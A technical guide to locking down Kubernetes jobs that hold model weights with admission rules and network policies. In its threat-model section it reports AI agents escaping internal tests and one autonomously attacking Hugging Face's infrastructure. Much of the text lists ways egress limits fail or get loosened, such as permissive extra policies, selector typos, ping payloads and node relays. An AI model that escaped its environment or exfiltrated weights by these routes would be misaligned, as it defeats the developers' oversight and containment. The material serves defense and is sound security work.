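# Enforcing network policies and egress limits at admission for Kubernetes jobs that hold model weights

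## What must be prevented, and where can Kubernetes prevent it?

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. AI developers often use it to train models and serve them to users. Both kinds of job have to load the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. Any program that can read the weights and connect to the internet could send them out. Kubernetes offers two places to stop this. At *admission*, the stage at which it checks a request before storing it, a cluster can refuse a job whose specification does not place it under a restrictive network policy. Once the job is running, the network can drop connections that the policy does not allow.

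### Why a copied model cannot be recovered

Weights are files, and a copy works as well as the original. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the policy institute RAND (2026) contrast weights with a developer's know-how, which sits in source code, documents, conversations and people's heads and generally cannot be isolated as a single digital artifact. Weights are such an artifact, so a developer knows exactly what to guard, but a thief who gets the whole file needs little more than suitable hardware and software to run the model.

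The thief can also use the model without its deployment safeguards, which is the reason Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives for protecting weights. Some of those safeguards are programs separate from the model. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic runs classifiers that monitor inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone running stolen weights on other machines would leave the classifiers out.

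A developer cannot revoke stolen weights the way an administrator can reset a stolen password. Even if the developer retrains or replaces its own model, the stolen copy keeps working and the thief can duplicate it. An alarm that goes off after the transfer has finished is too late, but one that goes off partway through may not be, which is why Anthropic also limits the rate of outbound traffic.

Attackers can steal weights without using a job's network connections, and rules about Kubernetes jobs can't stop them from stealing a disk or bribing an administrator. According to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 distinct attack vectors against weights in a 2024 report for RAND, and considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

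### From a submitted job to a running pod

A *cluster* consists of a control plane and a set of worker machines called *nodes*, as Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* defines it. The control plane includes the API server, which receives requests; etcd, the database behind it; and a scheduler, which assigns work to nodes. An engineer starts a training job by sending the API server a specification, a text that describes what should run. A shortened one might look like this:

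```yaml
apiVersion: batch/v1
kind: Job
metadata:
  name: finetune-17
  namespace: weights-training
spec:
  template:
    metadata:
      labels:
        egress-profile: weights
    spec:
      hostNetwork: false
      restartPolicy: Never
      containers:
      - name: trainer
        image: registry.internal/trainer:4.2
```

The *namespace* is a named division of the cluster within which administrators can grant permissions and set network policies. The part under `template` describes a *pod*, the smallest unit Kubernetes runs, which consists of one or more containers (programs packaged with the files they need) that share a network address. A *label* is a key and a value attached to an object so that other objects can select it. The label `egress-profile: weights` has no built-in meaning and matters only if someone has written a NetworkPolicy (the standard object that lists a pod's allowed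 connections) that selects pods with this label. It is set in the template so that every pod of the job gets it, because a label on the Job object alone would not reach the pods.

A Kubernetes job goes through eight steps from submission to running program. The first six handle only descriptions of the job, and network packets are involved only in the last two.

| Step | Component | What it works on |
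|---|---|---|
| Authentication | API server | The sender's credentials |
| Authorization | API server | The sender, the action, and the object's type and name |
| Mutating admission | API server and webhooks | The full specification, which it may change |
| Validating admission | API server and webhooks | The full specification, which it may only accept or refuse |
| Storage | API server and etcd | The accepted specification |
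| Scheduling | Scheduler | The stored pod and the available nodes |
| Network set-up | Container runtime and network plugin | The pod's network connection and the filters on it |
| Container start | Kubelet and container runtime | The program, whose packets now meet those filters |

Authorization can control whether an engineer may create Jobs in `weights-training`, but not what those Jobs may contain. According to the Kubernetes documentation on API access, admission modules can access the contents of the object, which authorization modules cannot. A rule about labels or host networking therefore has to be enforced at admission. If a cluster has several authorization modules, approval from any one of them is enough, whereas a single refusal at admission rejects the request, so adding a validating rule can only narrow what gets through.

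Admission has two phases, according to the Kubernetes page on admission control. In the mutating phase, built-in code or a *webhook* (an outside service that the API server calls) may change the specification, for instance by adding a missing label. A change by one webhook can cause the API server to call earlier ones again. The validating phase follows and cannot change anything. Requirements that must hold belong there, because a mutating webhook could undo a correction made by an earlier one.

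A stored Job starts only when a *controller* acts on it. A controller is a loop that compares the state someone has asked for with the actual state and requests changes to close the gap. Kubernetes' *Controllers* explains that the Job controller runs no containers itself but sends the API server requests to create the pods. Each of those requests goes through authentication, authorization and admission again, with the controller as the sender, so the cluster can check both the Job and each pod. A check on Jobs alone would miss pods that people create directly or through another kind of controller. Checking only pods would catch those too, but the API server would accept a Job and then reject its pods, leaving the engineer to find out why none appear.

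Once the scheduler has picked a node, the kubelet, the Kubernetes agent on that node, mounts the pod's storage and has the container runtime prepare an isolated environment. The runtime loads the *network plugin*, also called a CNI plugin, which connects the pod to the cluster's network and, if it supports network policies, filters the pod's traffic. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Conditions*, this set-up happens before the kubelet pulls images or creates the job's containers. The plugin can therefore install the filter when the pod has a network but none of its code is running. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* requires that, once a conforming plugin has processed a policy, new pods are isolated from the moment any of their containers starts.

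### Three adversaries and what each can change

The first adversary is an outsider who has compromised code inside a permitted job, perhaps by tampering with a library that the training program imports. *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the RAND report's lead author, includes such supply-chain attacks among the routes to stolen weights. The attacker's code has whatever access the job has. It can read the weights in memory, try to connect to any address, and disguise data as ordinary traffic. It cannot relabel its own pod from inside the container, because the label is stored in the cluster's database and changing it requires an authorized request to the API server.

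By default, Kubernetes gives each pod a token for a service account, an identity that programs use to call the API server. If that account is allowed to create pods or edit labels, compromised code in the pod can send the same requests as a staff member. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* recommends turning off automatic mounting of these tokens.

An insider who is allowed to submit jobs has a different kind of power because they write the job specification, including the image, command, labels, storage volumes, service account, and any request for the host's network. According to the same guidance, permission to create workloads in a namespace implicitly grants access to the secrets and storage volumes that pods there can mount, and to the API rights of every service account in the namespace. An engineer who is not cleared to read the weights could therefore read them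 by submitting a pod that mounts the right volume. The Kubernetes guidance therefore treats boundaries within a namespace as weak and recommends separate namespaces for different levels of trust. This is a good reason to give weight-bearing jobs (jobs with at least one pod that can read the weights) their own namespace.

A network policy that selects pods by label does little against this person, who can leave the label off, so admission rules matter most here. They do not fully protect against insiders. Anthropic had more than 100 security controls around its weights and still said it had to keep working on more sophisticated insider threats.

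The third adversary is an AI agent, a model running inside a job with tools to write and execute code. It starts from much the same position as the outsider's code, except that it does not have to break in, because the developer put it there. A developer that uses agents for research may well also let them submit jobs, which gives them the insider's powers too. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure, and OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models were responsible. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes that attack alongside escapes from internal testing by Anthropic's models. Although the attack was a break-in at another company and not a theft of weights, it is direct evidence that agents will look for, and find, a network route out of a test environment. The plan of action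 in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* begins with network and access protections across the company's research infrastructure, followed by confined execution.

Network policies and admission rules work against all three only if the nodes and the control plane are sound. The API server has to run the rules as written, nobody may write to etcd without going through the API server, and the operating system and network plugin on each node have to apply the filters. Someone with full control of a node could remove the filters or read the weights from another pod's memory, and no admission rule would stop them.

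This is a large assumption, and it partly depends on admission. Users who can run *privileged* pods, which have extensive access to the underlying machine, can take over the node. If a cluster checks labels but admits privileged pods, an insider can still get around the label. Kubernetes recommends enforcing its Baseline or Restricted Pod Security Standard, two ready-made sets of restrictions, wherever administrators do not fully trust the people creating pods.

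The `nodes/proxy` permission lets its holder run commands in every pod on a node through the kubelet, bypassing both admission control and the audit log. `get` access is enough, even though it looks read-only. No admission rule can close this gap, so administrators have to withhold the permission.

### Checking a specification and filtering traffic

Enforcing egress limits (limits on the connections a pod may open to anything outside it) at admission takes two steps. Admission can guarantee properties of a pod's specification, such as that every pod accepted while the rule is in force has the label `egress-profile: weights` and does not use the host's network. The network must then enforce whatever limits that specification selects. Either step can fail while the other works.

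Built-in admission rules are written in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing conditions. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* lists the inputs available to a rule as the submitted object, its previous version if there is one, details of the request such as the sender's name, an optional settings object, the namespace, and a way to check the sender's permissions. The rule cannot examine the pod's traffic, because the pod does not exist yet. It also cannot query the network plugin. Kubernetes' *KEP-3488* (2022), the design document for these policies, states that they are not expected to ever make requests to external systems.

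A webhook can make such requests. It could look up whether the right policy exists or test whether the plugin is responding. But it is another service to run and secure, it delays each request, and operators must choose whether to refuse every job or let jobs through unchecked when it is down. It also checks conditions only at submission, and they could change during a training job, which may run for weeks.

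The plugin has the opposite limitation. It handles real packets, but a standard network policy works on addresses, ports and protocols, so it cannot distinguish a fragment of the weights from a log message sent to the same destination. The plugin also restricts only the pods that a policy selects, and Kubernetes allows all outbound connections from the rest. If the engineer types `egress-profile: weight`, without the final *s*, the label is still valid and the API server stores the pod. No policy selects it, so if nothing else restricts the namespace, the pod starts with every outbound connection open. No component has malfunctioned, and nobody gets an error message. An admission rule that requires the exact value would have refused the pod.

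Kubernetes will also store a NetworkPolicy without warning in a cluster whose plugin doesn't support network policies, where it has no effect. Every pod could have the right label, pass every admission check, and still connect to anywhere. A plugin that does support policies needs time to process a new one, and a pod created in the meantime may start unprotected. The Kubernetes API doesn't show when processing has finished, so an administrator can only check whether a policy is in force by trying a forbidden connection from inside a pod.

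## What does a network policy promise, and who can loosen it?

A NetworkPolicy applies within one namespace, and its rules can only permit connections, either outbound (egress) or inbound (ingress). Once a policy selects a pod, the network plugin drops any connection that no policy permits. Because rules only add permissions, policies are easy to combine, but anyone who can add one to the namespace can permit more connections to or from a job that holds model weights.

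### How egress policies combine

A pod may open any outbound connection until some policy selects it and has `Egress` in its `policyTypes` list. From then on the pod counts as isolated for egress, in the terms of the Kubernetes documentation, and may open only the connections that at least one such policy allows. Let S(p) be the set of egress policies that select pod p, A(n) the set of connections that policy n allows, and U the set of all possible connections. The connections that p may open are then:

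```
Allowed(p) = U                            if S(p) = ∅
Allowed(p) = ⋃ A(n)  over all n in S(p)   if S(p) ≠ ∅
```

The first policy to select a pod shrinks the set from U to A(n), which is usually far smaller. Policies combine by union, so each later policy either enlarges the set or leaves it unchanged, and the order in which the plugin reads them doesn't matter.

A policy can contain several egress rules, each with a `to` part for destinations and a `ports` part. A connection has to match both parts of a rule. Destinations can be pods in the same namespace, all pods in certain namespaces, particular pods in particular namespaces, or a range of IP addresses. If the destination is another pod, that pod's own ingress policies must also allow the connection, a check that doesn't apply to servers on the internet.

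This strict policy for training jobs uses the label from the earlier job specification:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: weights-strict
  namespace: weights-training
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      egress-profile: weights
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          egress-profile: weights
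  egress:
  - to:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          egress-profile: weights
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          k8s-app: kube-dns
    ports:
    - protocol: UDP
      port: 53
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 53
```

The selected pods may connect to each other and to the cluster's DNS servers, which translate names into addresses. The policy also restricts ingress because Kubernetes permits reply traffic on every allowed connection, so data can leave through a connection that someone else opened. If the policy covered only egress, a program in an unrestricted pod could connect to compromised code in the trainer and receive the weights in the reply.

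A small mistake in a policy file can undo much of the policy without causing an error. If the author leaves out `policyTypes`, Kubernetes assumes `Ingress` and adds `Egress` only when the policy contains egress rules. A policy meant to block all outbound traffic has no egress rules, so omitting the field would leave that traffic open. Red Hat's *Chapter 18. NetworkPolicy*, a reference for the object's fields, therefore says that such a policy must list `Egress` explicitly.

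A single hyphen can matter as much. In the DNS rule above, `namespaceSelector` and `podSelector` form one entry, and a destination must match both. A hyphen before `podSelector` would split them into two entries, and a destination would need to match only one. The rule would then allow port 53 on every pod in `kube-system`, and on any pod in `weights-training` with the label `k8s-app: kube-dns`. An insider who can create pods could give that label to an unrestricted pod and use it as a relay.

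### How a second policy cancels the strict one

Suppose a trainer with the label `egress-profile: weights` tries to open a TCP connection to port 443 at 203.0.113.10, which stands for any server on the internet. If `weights-strict` is the only policy in the namespace, S(p) contains just that policy, which allows connections to other labeled pods and to the DNS servers on port 53. The address belongs to neither, so the plugin drops the connection.

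An engineer who wants to download a debugging tool then adds this:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: debug-egress
  namespace: weights-training
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
  - {}
```

The empty selector picks every pod in the namespace, and the empty rule matches every destination and port. The calculation becomes:

```
Allowed(p) = A(weights-strict) ∪ A(debug-egress)
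           = A(weights-strict) ∪ U
           = U
```

The same connection now goes through. Nobody has edited `weights-strict`, the trainer still has the right label, and an admission rule that checks the label would still accept the pod. Adding a third, stricter policy would not block the connection, because a NetworkPolicy cannot deny what another one allows, so someone has to delete or change `debug-egress`.

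A less obvious policy could do the same damage. One that allows TCP port 443 to every address might pass a review as ordinary web access, yet it is enough to upload the weights to almost any storage service. A policy that allows a single address is also enough if the thief controls the machine there. `weights-strict` shows only the minimum that the trainer can reach, so a reviewer who wants to know everything it can reach has to read every policy in the namespace that selects the pod.

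### The limits of a correct policy

Even when `weights-strict` is the only policy in the namespace, it does nothing without a plugin that enforces NetworkPolicies. A NetworkPolicy also cannot turn on logging for blocked connections, so a failed attempt to send the weights out may leave no trace unless the plugin has its own logging.

The guarantee covers TCP, UDP and, where the plugin supports it, SCTP. Kubernetes leaves the behavior undefined for all other protocols. Under a policy that denies everything, some plugins drop ICMP, the protocol behind the `ping` command, and others let it through. Ping packets can carry arbitrary bytes, so compromised code might be able to use them to send data out even when the policy allows no egress.

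Traffic between a pod and the node it runs on is always allowed, whatever addresses the policy lists. Nodes often run agents that collect logs or forward requests. If an agent accepts data from pods and sends it to an outside service, the trainer can send data through the agent even though its own policy doesn't allow that destination. Administrators have to restrict what the agent accepts and where it sends data. The policy may also have no effect on a pod that uses the host's network, because most plugins cannot distinguish the pod's traffic from the node's.

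Policy rules that use address ranges are unreliable when Kubernetes rewrites addresses. A pod often connects to a Service, a stable address that stands for one or more machines, and the cluster replaces it with the address of a particular machine. Kubernetes doesn't define whether the network plugin checks the policy before or after this replacement. If a Service leads outside the cluster, a rule written for the outside address may therefore not apply to the connection, depending on the plugin and the cloud provider.

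A pod that starts before the plugin has processed a new policy may open a connection that the policy would block. Kubernetes leaves it to each plugin whether a policy change affects open connections, so an upload that starts before the policy is applied could continue afterward.

An administrator can avoid this by creating the policy along with the namespace, checking that a test pod cannot make a forbidden connection, and only then letting anyone submit jobs. If the policy is in the same file as the job, the job's pod may start before the plugin has processed the policy. Once the plugin has processed it, the plugin may apply a new pod's restrictions slightly before its permissions, so at worst the pod briefly has no connections. A program that cannot tolerate this can use an *init container*, which runs before the main one, to wait until the servers it needs respond.

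If an administrator discovers `debug-egress` and deletes it, the plugin will refuse new connections, but an upload already in progress may continue. The same is true when a pod's labels change. Deleting the pod is more reliable because it stops the program that is sending the data.

### Restricting who may write policies

The most direct way to prevent loosening is to let only administrators create, change or delete NetworkPolicies in namespaces that hold weights. Kubernetes' role-based access control (RBAC) grants permissions by type of object, so an engineer can submit Jobs without being able to write policies:

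```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: job-submitter
  namespace: weights-training
rules:
- apiGroups: ["batch"]
  resources: ["jobs"]
  verbs: ["create", "get", "list", "watch", "delete"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
```

The role grants no write access to NetworkPolicies. It also doesn't let an engineer edit a running pod, since changing the pod's label could stop `weights-strict` from selecting it, or create Services, which can expose a pod to connections from outside. RBAC permissions are additive, like those in NetworkPolicies, so this role can't remove access that another role grants. An engineer who also holds the built-in `edit` role, which includes write access to NetworkPolicies, can still add `debug-egress`.

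Deployment tools need the same scrutiny as people. They often have broad permissions, and many Kubernetes packages install their own policies. An engineer who cannot write a policy directly may be able to commit one to a repository that such a tool deploys from.

People can also loosen a policy by changing the labels on destinations. If a policy allowed traffic to every namespace labeled `trusted: yes`, anyone able to label a namespace could add it to the allowed destinations. The DNS rule in `weights-strict` avoids this by using `kubernetes.io/metadata.name`, which the control plane sets to the namespace's name and nobody can change. The policy's other egress rule relies on `egress-profile: weights`. An insider can put that label on a new pod, but the same policy then restricts that pod too.

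Developers without write access have to ask someone else to change their connections. *Tiered Network Policy*, from Tigera, the company behind the Calico plugin, criticizes the existing arrangement partly because developers should be able to adjust their own connections without filing support tickets. This is a minor drawback in a namespace reserved for jobs that hold model weights, where few people should be changing connections anyway. Scale is a harder problem, because a NetworkPolicy covers only one namespace. Administrators have to copy it into each new one, and a namespace that someone creates in a hurry has no protection until they do.

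### Rules that a namespace cannot override

ClusterNetworkPolicy is a newer object that covers many namespaces at once and can explicitly deny traffic. The idea comes from Kubernetes' *KEP-2091* (2021), which proposed separate policies for administrators. It explains that NetworkPolicy has no deny rules because its designers made it for developers, who can leave unwanted traffic out of their allow rules. Administrators need a different kind of policy to set limits that developers cannot lift.

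Each rule in a ClusterNetworkPolicy has one of three actions. `Accept` lets a connection through and `Deny` drops it, and both are final. `Pass` skips the remaining rules in the same tier and moves evaluation to the next tier. In an example from Google, reported by the technology news site SecurityBrief UK, applications may always reach shared login and monitoring services (`Accept`), may never reach a restricted vault namespace (`Deny`), and are otherwise subject to the developers' own policies (`Pass`).

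Unlike a NetworkPolicy, a ClusterNetworkPolicy does not isolate the pods it selects. According to Kubernetes' *API Object Overview*, its rules have only the effect written in them, so a connection that matches none of them continues to the next tier. People used to NetworkPolicy can easily get this wrong. Google Cloud's *Configure cluster network policies* offers a policy for restricting egress to certain address ranges. Its only rule accepts traffic from all namespaces to 10.0.0.0/8 and 192.168.0.0/16, two ranges common in private networks. On its own this policy blocks nothing, and it loosens existing restrictions because an `Accept` in the Admin tier overrides every NetworkPolicy. A trainer that `weights-strict` had kept off the company's internal network could now reach all of it.

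*NPEP-285*, the Kubernetes design document for ClusterNetworkPolicy, specifies that the plugin checks the Admin tier first, then NetworkPolicies, then the Baseline tier, and finally a built-in default that allows everything. Admin and Baseline rules both come from ClusterNetworkPolicies. Within each of these two tiers, policies have a priority from 0 to 1000. The plugin starts with the lowest number, reads each policy from top to bottom, and acts on the first rule that matches. If two policies in a tier have the same priority and could both match a connection, the plugin may use either, so administrators should give each policy its own number.

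For example, a cluster might have one policy in each tier. The Admin policy covers all pods in `weights-training`. It applies the `Pass` action to connections to other pods and denies the rest. The only NetworkPolicy is `weights-strict`. The Baseline policy denies connections from `weights-training` to any pod.

When a trainer tries to reach 203.0.113.10, the plugin evaluates the Admin tier first. The address does not belong to a pod, so the `Pass` rule does not match, but the `Deny` rule below it does. The plugin drops the packet without evaluating any NetworkPolicy, so `debug-egress` would make no difference. When the trainer contacts a DNS server, which is a pod, the `Pass` rule matches. The plugin then evaluates the NetworkPolicies and lets the packet through because `weights-strict` allows port 53.

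The table also includes connections to a notebook, a pod in another namespace where a researcher runs code interactively. It assumes that the receiving pods accept the connections.

| Connection | Admin tier | NetworkPolicy tier | Baseline tier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled trainer to an internet address | Deny | No check | No check | Dropped |
| Labeled trainer to a DNS server, port 53 | Pass | A rule allows it | No check | Accepted |
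| Labeled trainer to the notebook | Pass | A policy selects the trainer, but no rule matches | No check | Dropped |
| Unlabeled pod to the notebook | Pass | No policy selects the pod | Deny | Dropped |
| Labeled trainer to the notebook, with `debug-egress` added | Pass | A rule allows it | No check | Accepted |

With `debug-egress` in place, the trainer still can't reach the internet directly, but it can reach the notebook. If the notebook has internet access, it can forward whatever the trainer sends. An administrator can close this route with Admin-tier rules that pass connections to the namespaces the jobs need and deny all others.

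### What happens when no rule matches an isolated pod's connection?

Whether the trainer's connection to the notebook is blocked depends on what "match" means, and the documentation is inconsistent in its wording. In Google Cloud's description of the NetworkPolicy tier, a match allows the traffic and anything without a match proceeds to the Baseline tier. The Kubernetes overview also sends unmatched traffic to the Baseline tier. If "match" meant a matching rule, the trainer's connection would proceed to that tier and, in a cluster with no rules there, be allowed by default. NetworkPolicies could then never block anything in such a cluster.

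Kubernetes' *API Specification* defines `Pass` as handing traffic to the NetworkPolicies that select the pod, and on to the Baseline tier only if "the pod is not selected by any NetworkPolicies". A policy that selects the pod therefore keeps traffic from reaching the Baseline tier, even if none of the policy's rules match the connection. `weights-strict` selects the trainer, so the plugin drops the connection in the NetworkPolicy tier.

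That definition comes from v1alpha1, an earlier version of the API in which Admin and Baseline policies were separate kinds of object. Kubernetes' *API update for v1alpha2* confirms that the model stayed the same when the two became ClusterNetworkPolicy. Tigera also says of the current version that if a policy selects a pod and none of its rules match, the traffic never reaches the Baseline tier. The reference implementation documented in Kubernetes' *Policy Evaluators* is consistent with this: each tier can accept a packet, deny it or pass it on, and Baseline rules take effect only if no earlier policy has accepted or denied it.

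The specification is less clear about a pod that only an ingress policy selects. The more sensible reading is that the pod's outbound connections continue to the Baseline tier, because NetworkPolicy treats the two directions independently and such a pod is not isolated for egress. Read literally, though, the sentence about selection would keep outbound connections away from that tier as well as inbound ones. An administrator who relies on either reading should test it on the plugin in use.

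Baseline rules are therefore a weak defense against deliberate loosening. `debug-egress` selects every pod in its namespace, so the Baseline tier no longer applies to any of their outbound connections. Baseline rules are useful for pods missed by accident, such as one with the misspelled label `egress-profile: weight`. Only a `Deny` in the Admin tier can stop someone who can write NetworkPolicies from loosening the limits.

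### Why denying every namespace leaves the internet open

Google Cloud also gives a policy for isolating a sensitive namespace. Its egress rule denies connections to all namespaces:

```yaml
  egress:
  - action: Deny
    name: deny-all-egress
    to:
    - namespaces:
        matchLabels: {}
```

The policy blocks traffic between the sensitive namespace and the cluster's other pods, but it does not itself block traffic to the internet, although Google Cloud describes it as blocking any traffic to or from the namespace. A `namespaces` entry selects only pods, so a connection to an internet server does not match the rule and continues to the NetworkPolicies. If none of them isolates the sending pod and no Baseline rule stops the connection, it goes through.

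An earlier form of this example appears in KEP-2091, where the aim was only to isolate a namespace from other traffic inside the cluster. The proposal left outside traffic for later versions, and its policies could not match outside addresses at all. The API has since gained a `networks` entry, which takes address ranges. With it, an administrator can write the Admin policy used in the table:

```yaml
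apiVersion: policy.networking.k8s.io/v1alpha2
kind: ClusterNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: weights-no-internet
spec:
  tier: Admin
  priority: 10
  subject:
    namespaces:
      matchLabels:
        kubernetes.io/metadata.name: weights-training
  egress:
  - name: pass-pod-traffic
    action: Pass
    to:
    - namespaces: {}
  - name: deny-all-addresses
    action: Deny
    to:
    - networks:
      - "0.0.0.0/0"
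      - "::/0"
```

The number after the slash is how many leading bits of an address must match. With zero, every address matches, so `0.0.0.0/0` covers all IPv4 addresses and `::/0` all IPv6 addresses. If the administrator forgot the IPv6 range, pods with IPv6 addresses could still send traffic out over IPv6.

The two ranges include the cluster's own addresses, so without the `Pass` rule the policy would cut trainers off from each other and from DNS. Kubernetes' design document recommends placing such a rule first for this reason. The policy selects the whole namespace by its fixed name label and ignores `egress-profile`, so a pod whose `egress-profile` label is misspelled still cannot reach the internet.

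The `Deny` rule also blocks some connections that a job may need. Nodes are not pods, and `namespaces` entries leave out pods on the host's network, so the job cannot reach a server at a node's address. It also cannot reach a storage service outside the cluster. An administrator can add a rule for such an address above the `Deny`. `Pass` is the safer action because a NetworkPolicy must still allow the connection, whereas `Accept` would open the address to every pod in `weights-training`.

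Other Admin policies can change the result. Google's policy that accepts traffic to private address ranges has priority 60, so the plugin reaches the `Deny` at priority 10 first. If someone gave Google's policy priority 5, every trainer could connect to those ranges. Google Cloud also suggests a policy at priority 20 that accepts DNS traffic from all pods, but the `Pass` at priority 10 makes the plugin skip it, so the trainers can look up names only because `weights-strict` allows it.

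`weights-no-internet` does not cover inbound connections, and the Admin tier may not be able to block them completely. In the v1alpha1 Kubernetes specification, ingress rules can name only namespaces and pods as sources. A person who can write NetworkPolicies could therefore allow an outside machine to connect to a trainer and, if the network provides a route, collect the weights in the replies. Administrators still have to restrict who can write NetworkPolicies, even with this rule in force.

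ClusterNetworkPolicy is a separate type of object, so RBAC can give developers access to NetworkPolicies and reserve ClusterNetworkPolicies for administrators. KEP-2091 proposed that only the cluster-admin role should be able to edit its predecessor by default. It also noted the drawback that a developer who can list only the policies in one namespace may see that they allow a connection but have no way to find out why it fails.

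### Which clusters support ClusterNetworkPolicy

On 2 June 2026, Seetharaman announced the release that introduced ClusterNetworkPolicy (*Network Policy API v0.2.0 released*, 2026). The object's API version is v1alpha2, so the project may still remove it or change it incompatibly before it reaches beta (Kubernetes, *Versioning*). The maintainers expected it to reach beta around KubeCon North America 2026.

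Copying rules from older documents is risky because version 0.2.0 renamed the `Allow` action to `Accept`, replaced the `ports` field with `protocols`, and cut the maximum number of rules from 100 to 25. Google Cloud still gives a limit of 100 rules for each direction, so a long policy that works there may not work elsewhere.

Calico, Kube-OVN and the reference implementation, kube-network-policies, already supported the object when Seetharaman announced the release. Cilium, another widely used plugin, added it in version 1.20 on 30 July (Vibert and Chaiehloudj, 2026, *Cilium 1.20*). GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes service, supports it on clusters that use the Dataplane V2 networking layer. Google's instructions for configuring the policies require version 1.36.0-gke.4447000 or later, but its advice on choosing a policy type gives 1.36.1-gke.1067000, which satisfies both.

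On Cilium, an administrator must install the object's definition and turn on support in a separate setting. Cilium's *Network Policy* mentions another setting that affects `weights-no-internet`. By default, Cilium applies address ranges only to machines outside the cluster, whereas the Kubernetes API requires them to cover pods and nodes as well. With the default, the `Deny` rule blocks the internet but not connections to other nodes. Changing the setting to meet the API's requirement also affects ordinary NetworkPolicies. If one of them allows 10.0.0.0/8, a range that many clusters also use internally, it will start allowing connections to pods and nodes in that range. Administrators should check existing policies for such rules before changing the setting.

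If a plugin does not recognize a kind of destination in a rule, Kubernetes' specification requires it to err on the side of blocking. It must treat an unreadable `Deny` or `Pass` rule as denying everything, and ignore an unreadable rule that permits traffic. An administrator would probably notice a rule that denies everything quickly, because jobs would stop working. ClusterNetworkPolicy also has a status field, which Google Cloud uses to report whether the network has processed a policy. The API does not prescribe what plugins put there, so the field cannot replace a test connection on every cluster.

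Clusters without ClusterNetworkPolicy can often use a plugin's own equivalent, such as Calico's GlobalNetworkPolicy, which can deny traffic explicitly. StackRox, a Kubernetes security company, gives an example policy that stops pods across a cluster from connecting to port 10250, where each node's kubelet accepts requests. According to Tigera, Calico also lets administrators create any number of tiers. These policies work only with the plugin they were made for, so a developer that changes plugins has to rewrite and retest them.

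Cilium's equivalent is CiliumClusterwideNetworkPolicy. Google Cloud's *Control cluster-wide communication using network policies* lists minimum GKE versions in the 1.28 and 1.29 series, so it is available on much older clusters than ClusterNetworkPolicy. GKE allows up to 1,000 of these policies per cluster and does not support rules about the content of requests. Google Cloud says they override the policies in individual namespaces, but Cilium says they belong to the same tier as NetworkPolicies and that mixing the types can allow traffic unintentionally. Google's examples only list permitted connections, which does not stop a namespace policy from adding more. An administrator has to write an explicit deny rule to forbid a destination.

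The difference in tier also matters when a developer moves from Cilium's object to the Kubernetes one, because an `Accept` in the Admin tier overrides Cilium's cluster-wide policies as well as the NetworkPolicies. If an administrator added Google's rule for private address ranges while an older Cilium policy still blocked those ranges, the trainers could connect to them again.

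## How does an admission rule tie a weight-bearing job to a restrictive policy?

The `weights-strict` policy restricts only pods labeled `egress-profile: weights`, so an admission rule can tie a job to the policy by refusing any pod without that label. The administrator has to decide which pods the rule covers. The rule also has to hold for as long as a pod runs, because people and programs can change a pod's labels after it starts.

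### Which jobs hold weights?

If an administrator relies on engineers to label jobs that load weights, an engineer could forget the label, or an insider could leave it off on purpose. Either way, the job would look exactly like one without weights.

A rule can instead use facts that the specification has to contain for the job to work, such as its namespace, service account and storage volumes. This CEL expression is true if a pod mounts a volume through a claim (a named request for storage) whose name begins with `weights-`:

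```
has(object.spec.volumes) && object.spec.volumes.exists(v,
  has(v.persistentVolumeClaim) &&
  v.persistentVolumeClaim.claimName.startsWith('weights-'))
```

The expression checks the name of the claim, not the files on the volume. If someone copies the weights to a volume whose claim is called `scratch`, the next pod to mount it won't match. The container image is even less reliable, because an image can contain weights under any name. According to Kubernetes' *Pods*, the image is also one of the few parts of a running pod's specification that an update can change.

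Weights that a program downloads at run time don't appear in the specification. The API server receives the name of an image and perhaps a command. Minutes later, the program uses a credential to fetch the weights from a storage service, whose address may be inside the image or in a file that the program downloads first. A pod can also get weights from another pod. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the pods that update a model regularly send new weights to the pods that generate its answers.

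The namespace is the most reliable of these facts because administrators can restrict access to weights by namespace. If the storage service releases weights only to service accounts in `weights-training`, a pod in another namespace cannot download them, whatever its specification contains. The rule can then treat every pod in `weights-training` as weight-bearing. It will also restrict some pods that hold no weights, such as one that only charts training progress, and their owners will have to move them to another namespace if they need internet access.

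A developer could go further and treat every pod in the cluster as weight-bearing unless an administrator exempts its namespace. Kubernetes considered this kind of rule in KEP-3488, which aims to make it easy for new namespaces to start with the most restrictive settings and for administrators to loosen them. The rule suits a cluster used only for training. In a shared cluster, so many teams might need exemptions that administrators would stop reviewing requests carefully.

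### Opting in to restriction, or restricting by default

`weights-strict` is an opt-in policy, since a pod without the right label escapes it. A policy can also restrict every pod except those with a label that relaxes the limits:

```yaml
  podSelector:
    matchExpressions:
    - key: egress-profile
      operator: NotIn
      values: [open]
```

`NotIn` matches pods whose `egress-profile` label has any value other than `open`, and pods without that label. The table compares this selector with `weights-strict`, assuming no other policy selects the pod. In the last column, an admission rule controls who may use `open`.

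| Label on the pod | `weights-strict` alone | `weights-strict` plus a rule that requires its label | Restriction by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `egress-profile: weights` | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| None | Unrestricted | Refused | Restricted |
| `egress-profile: weight` | Unrestricted | Refused | Restricted |
| `egress-profile: open` | Unrestricted | Refused | Unrestricted if the rule permits it, otherwise refused |

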